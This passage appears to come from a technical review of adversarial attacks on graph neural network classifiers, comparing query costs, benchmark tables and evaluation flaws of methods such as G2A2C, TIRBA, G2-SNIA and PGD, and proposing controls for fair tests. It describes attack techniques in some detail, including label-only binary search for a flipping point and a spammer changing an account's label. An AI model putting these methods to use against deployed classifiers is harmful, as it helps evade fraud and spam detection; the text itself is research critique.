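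Suppose a victim changes its prediction once $2a + b$ reaches 4, where $a$ and $b$ are the sizes of two changes. The attacker increases $a$ alone and finds, by repeatedly halving the search range, that the label flips at 2. Increasing $b$ alone flips it at 4, so $a$ is twice as effective. Seven queries narrow the flipping point from a range of 0 to 8 to an interval of about 0.06. Each measurement takes several queries instead of one, but the attacker doesn't need class scores or a policy.

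This approach requires an initial successful attack, since otherwise there is no flipping point to measure. It also works better when the attacker can adjust the size of a change in small steps. An attacker limited to one edge and 20 words may have neither an initial success nor such fine control. The attacker could start with a node that exceeds the budget and remove features for as long as the prediction stays wrong.

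*Cluster Attack* lists Mu and colleagues' 2021 label-only method for changing edges in graph classification. The method nudges the changes in random directions and uses only the signs of the resulting differences to decide how to continue. *Hard Label Black Box Node Injection Attack on Graph Neural Networks* extends an earlier edge attack to injected nodes. Better starting features raised its success rate and reduced the size of the change, but results on datasets with few classes still needed improvement.

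RL-S2V also learns from labels alone, but so did the exhaustive search that slightly outperformed it.

### When a policy repays its training

A search that starts afresh pays for each target separately, while a policy pays most of its cost in advance. Let $Q$ be the number of training queries, $q$ the number of queries the trained policy needs per new target, and $s$ the number a separate search needs. The policy uses fewer queries in total once the number of targets $N$ satisfies

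$$N > \frac{Q}{s - q}$$

G2-SNIA, the attacker that adds one word at a time, had used about 6.6 million queries on Citeseer when it overtook the best surrogate-based attack. After training, it needs at most 54 queries per target. Cluster Attack uses about 5,200 per target on the same graph with ten targets. At these rates, G2-SNIA uses fewer queries in total, including training, after about 1,300 targets, or 3,300 if Cluster Attack can work with 40% of its queries. G2-SNIA trained on 6,000 pairs of target and desired class, so it had already used fewer queries on those than Cluster Attack would have.

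This is some evidence that sharing what the attacker learns across targets saves queries, although the two attacks have different budgets. But a spammer who wants to change the label of one account would need only a few thousand queries to run a separate search, compared with millions to train G2-SNIA in this way.

The saving on new targets also depends on how well the policy transfers to them, and G2-SNIA apparently used the same targets for training and testing. The case for a policy is strongest when the attacker can't query the new targets at all, and RL-S2V still lowered the victim's accuracy in that setting.

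Reusing a trained attack doesn't require reinforcement learning either. Tao and colleagues trained G-NIA with a surrogate model's gradients, and G-NIA attacks new targets without querying the victim model. An attacker could also run a separate search on some targets and train a network to reproduce the harmful features the search finds.

Neither Ju and colleagues nor Lan and Yuan give query counts for their attacks, although Lan and Yuan describe TIRBA as working under stringent query constraints. With one edge per target, one pass over 1,000 targets takes 1,000 queries and 100 passes take 100,000. Neither paper gives the number of passes, so it is impossible to work out when either policy would save more queries than its training used.

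Even when a paper publishes a query count, it needs to define what one query returns. One run of a GNN on the whole graph can return scores for every node, so an experimenter could test injected nodes for many distant targets at once. A query in Cluster Attack likewise returns the scores of all the nodes the attacker can observe. But a platform might answer a spammer's query with information about only one account.

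The strength of a random baseline also depends on its query count. If a random node has a 1% chance of changing a target's class, at least one of 300 independent attempts will succeed about 95% of the time. In GRABNEL's tests, random search had the same query budget as the other attacks. A random baseline with one attempt per target is much weaker than an attacker allowed thousands of queries.

### The gradient baseline in TIRBA's tests

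Lan and Yuan compare TIRBA with G2A2C and several attacks that don't use reinforcement learning. To make better use of queries, GCIA uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell similar examples from dissimilar ones. PGD is projected gradient descent. The table gives the GCN's misclassification rate with one injected node and one edge.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Pubmed |
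|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.8% | 31.6% | 21.5% | 23.7% |
| Random | 23.7% | 37.0% | 22.8% | 62.8% |
| TDGIA | 28.6% | 41.2% | 25.8% | 70.0% |
| GCIA | 34.5% | 45.6% | 28.3% | 77.9% |
| PGD | 48.0% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 69.2% |
| G2A2C | 33.1% | 53.7% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| TIRBA | 63.8% | 74.0% | 58.9% | 88.8% |

PGD beats G2A2C on the three graphs with binary features, by almost 15 points on Cora. G2A2C is 12 points ahead on Pubmed, but random injection already accounts for most of the damage there. G2A2C adds 18 points to the random rate and PGD adds 6. Across all four victims and four graphs, PGD beats G2A2C in 10 of 16 cases, all on the graphs with binary features.

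Lan and Yuan do not specify whether PGD used the victim's own gradients or a surrogate's, and the implications for reinforcement learning depend on which it was. If PGD used a surrogate's gradients, it beat G2A2C in most cases without any feedback from the victim, which would contradict the usual argument for query-based attacks. If it used the victim's gradients, its lead over G2A2C would be less surprising. But TIRBA would then have beaten an attack with more information by 16 points on Cora, which would suggest that PGD was far from the best possible gradient attack.

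TIRBA has the highest rate in all 16 cases. This supports the claim that its design works better than these competitors, subject to the reservation about its fractional features. The results can't show that the gain comes from reinforcement learning, because Lan and Yuan did not test a simpler search with the same guidance towards another class.

The ranking of G2A2C also changes between papers. On Cora, Ju and colleagues find that G2A2C beats TDGIA by 5.1 points against a GAT and by 7.3 against APPNP, while Lan and Yuan find that TDGIA leads by 2.2 and 8.3 points. In Lan and Yuan's tests against APPNP, G2A2C reaches 34.1%, slightly less than the 34.4% for random injection. A trained attacker that does no better than random injection may have had too little training or unsuitable settings, so its score is weak evidence about the method.

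### Matching figures for different victims

According to its caption, the main results table in the G2A2C paper covers attacks on a two-layer GCN. Twelve of its figures for Reddit, ogbn-products and Citeseer equal, to one decimal place, those Tao and colleagues had reported for a GAT. In each cell below, the first number is Tao and colleagues' misclassification rate for the GAT, and the second is Ju and colleagues' rate for the GCN.

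| Attack | Reddit | ogbn-products | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.45 / 8.5 | 24.34 / 24.3 | 21.09 / 21.1 |
| NIPA | 12.54 / 12.5 | 25.92 / 25.9 | 21.09 / 21.1 |
| AFGSM | 45.83 / 45.8 | 74.85 / 74.9 | 38.63 / 38.6 |
| G-NIA | 94.60 / 94.6 | 95.00 / 95.0 | 36.49 / 36.5 |

The clean rates that Tao and colleagues report for their own GCN are different: 8.15%, 21.01% and 22.04%.

The clean error rate for Citeseer also differs from the one in the GA2C preprint, where the GCN's accuracy was 70.3%, an error rate of 29.7%. G2A2C's final rate of 49.4% is 28 points above the clean rate in its own table and 20 points above the preprint's. Rerunning every attack on one trained GCN would show how large G2A2C's lead on these graphs is.

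### Rankings under equal conditions

Ngo and colleagues looked for this kind of problem in attacks that change existing edges. They criticise papers that test new attacks under better conditions than the baselines, use fixed data splits, or leave out targets with many neighbours. Their benchmark, published in May 2026, covers seven attacks, eight defences and six graphs in over 453,000 experiments.

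Each graph had five random splits into training, validation and test nodes. Every victim and surrogate used the settings that gave it the highest accuracy on clean validation nodes. Each attack ran three times per split, and all attacks used the same splits and the same rule for selecting 50 targets.

One of the seven attacks, L1D-RND, is a baseline that chooses edges using node degrees and features, without gradients or a trained model. The table gives a GCN's misclassification rate after each attack changed one edge per target. In Squirrel, a graph of Wikipedia pages, linked nodes often belong to different classes. On the arXiv graph, only three attacks finished within the 120-hour limit.

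| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Squirrel | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1D-RND | 13.2% | 10.9% | 24.9% | 16.0% |
| FGA | 27.9% | 35.6% | 62.4% | |
| Nettack | 29.6% | 33.7% | 1.9% | |
| PGD | 29.3% | 34.1% | 47.7% | |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% | 29.6% | 69.9% | 23.3% |
| SGA | 26.3% | 34.3% | 52.0% | 36.7% |
| GOttack | 28.5% | 35.9% | 13.3% | |

The ranking of the attacks depends heavily on the graph. PR-BCD is best on Cora and Squirrel, second worst on Pubmed, and well behind SGA on arXiv. Nettack is second on Cora but changes almost nothing on Squirrel. On the three citation graphs, with budgets of two to five edges, Nettack comes first in 36 of 48 combinations of graph, victim and budget. Testing only one of these settings could therefore make almost any of these attacks look like the strongest.

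The choice of victim and targets also affects the results. Tuning the victim instead of using fixed settings changed SGA's misclassification rate on GIN by an average of 15 points when the victim was retrained after the attack. For the targets with the most neighbours, misclassification rates were only 5% to 28%, even without a defence. Against defended victims on the citation graphs, L1D-RND was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion tests.

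None of the benchmark's seven attacks uses reinforcement learning, queries the victim or injects nodes, so the benchmark doesn't rank G2A2C or TIRBA. But it shows how easily the set-up can produce differences of a few points, and G2A2C's average lead over the best baseline is 3.8 points.

### Controls for a fair test

A test of whether reinforcement learning is needed would have to compare methods for using the same answers. It would need these controls:

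- Every attack faces the same trained victims, over several data splits, with the clean error rate reported next to the result.
- Every attack has the same limits on nodes, edges and features, and rounds binary features before each query.
- Every attack receives the same type of answer, either class scores or labels.
- The query count includes training and the selection of the best version, and the researchers report success at several totals, such as 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries per target.
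- The test targets play no part in training or model selection, and include nodes with many neighbours.
- All attacks stop under the same rule, such as at the first change of class.
- The competitors include random search with the same number of queries, one-feature-at-a-time search, Bayesian optimisation and zeroth-order search, each with a direct link to the target.

The test should also start every method from the same features, such as words common in the class that the victim model ranks second most likely. Otherwise, the benefit of a good starting point could be mistaken for a benefit of the learning method.

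The right baseline for reinforcement learning depends on how many targets the attacker has and whether it may query all of them. With one target, reinforcement learning would have to find a successful node with fewer queries than a search run for that target alone. When the attacker has thousands of targets and may query only some of them, a per-target search can't attack the rest, so the comparison should be with a generator trained without reinforcement learning, either on a surrogate's gradients or on the results of earlier searches.
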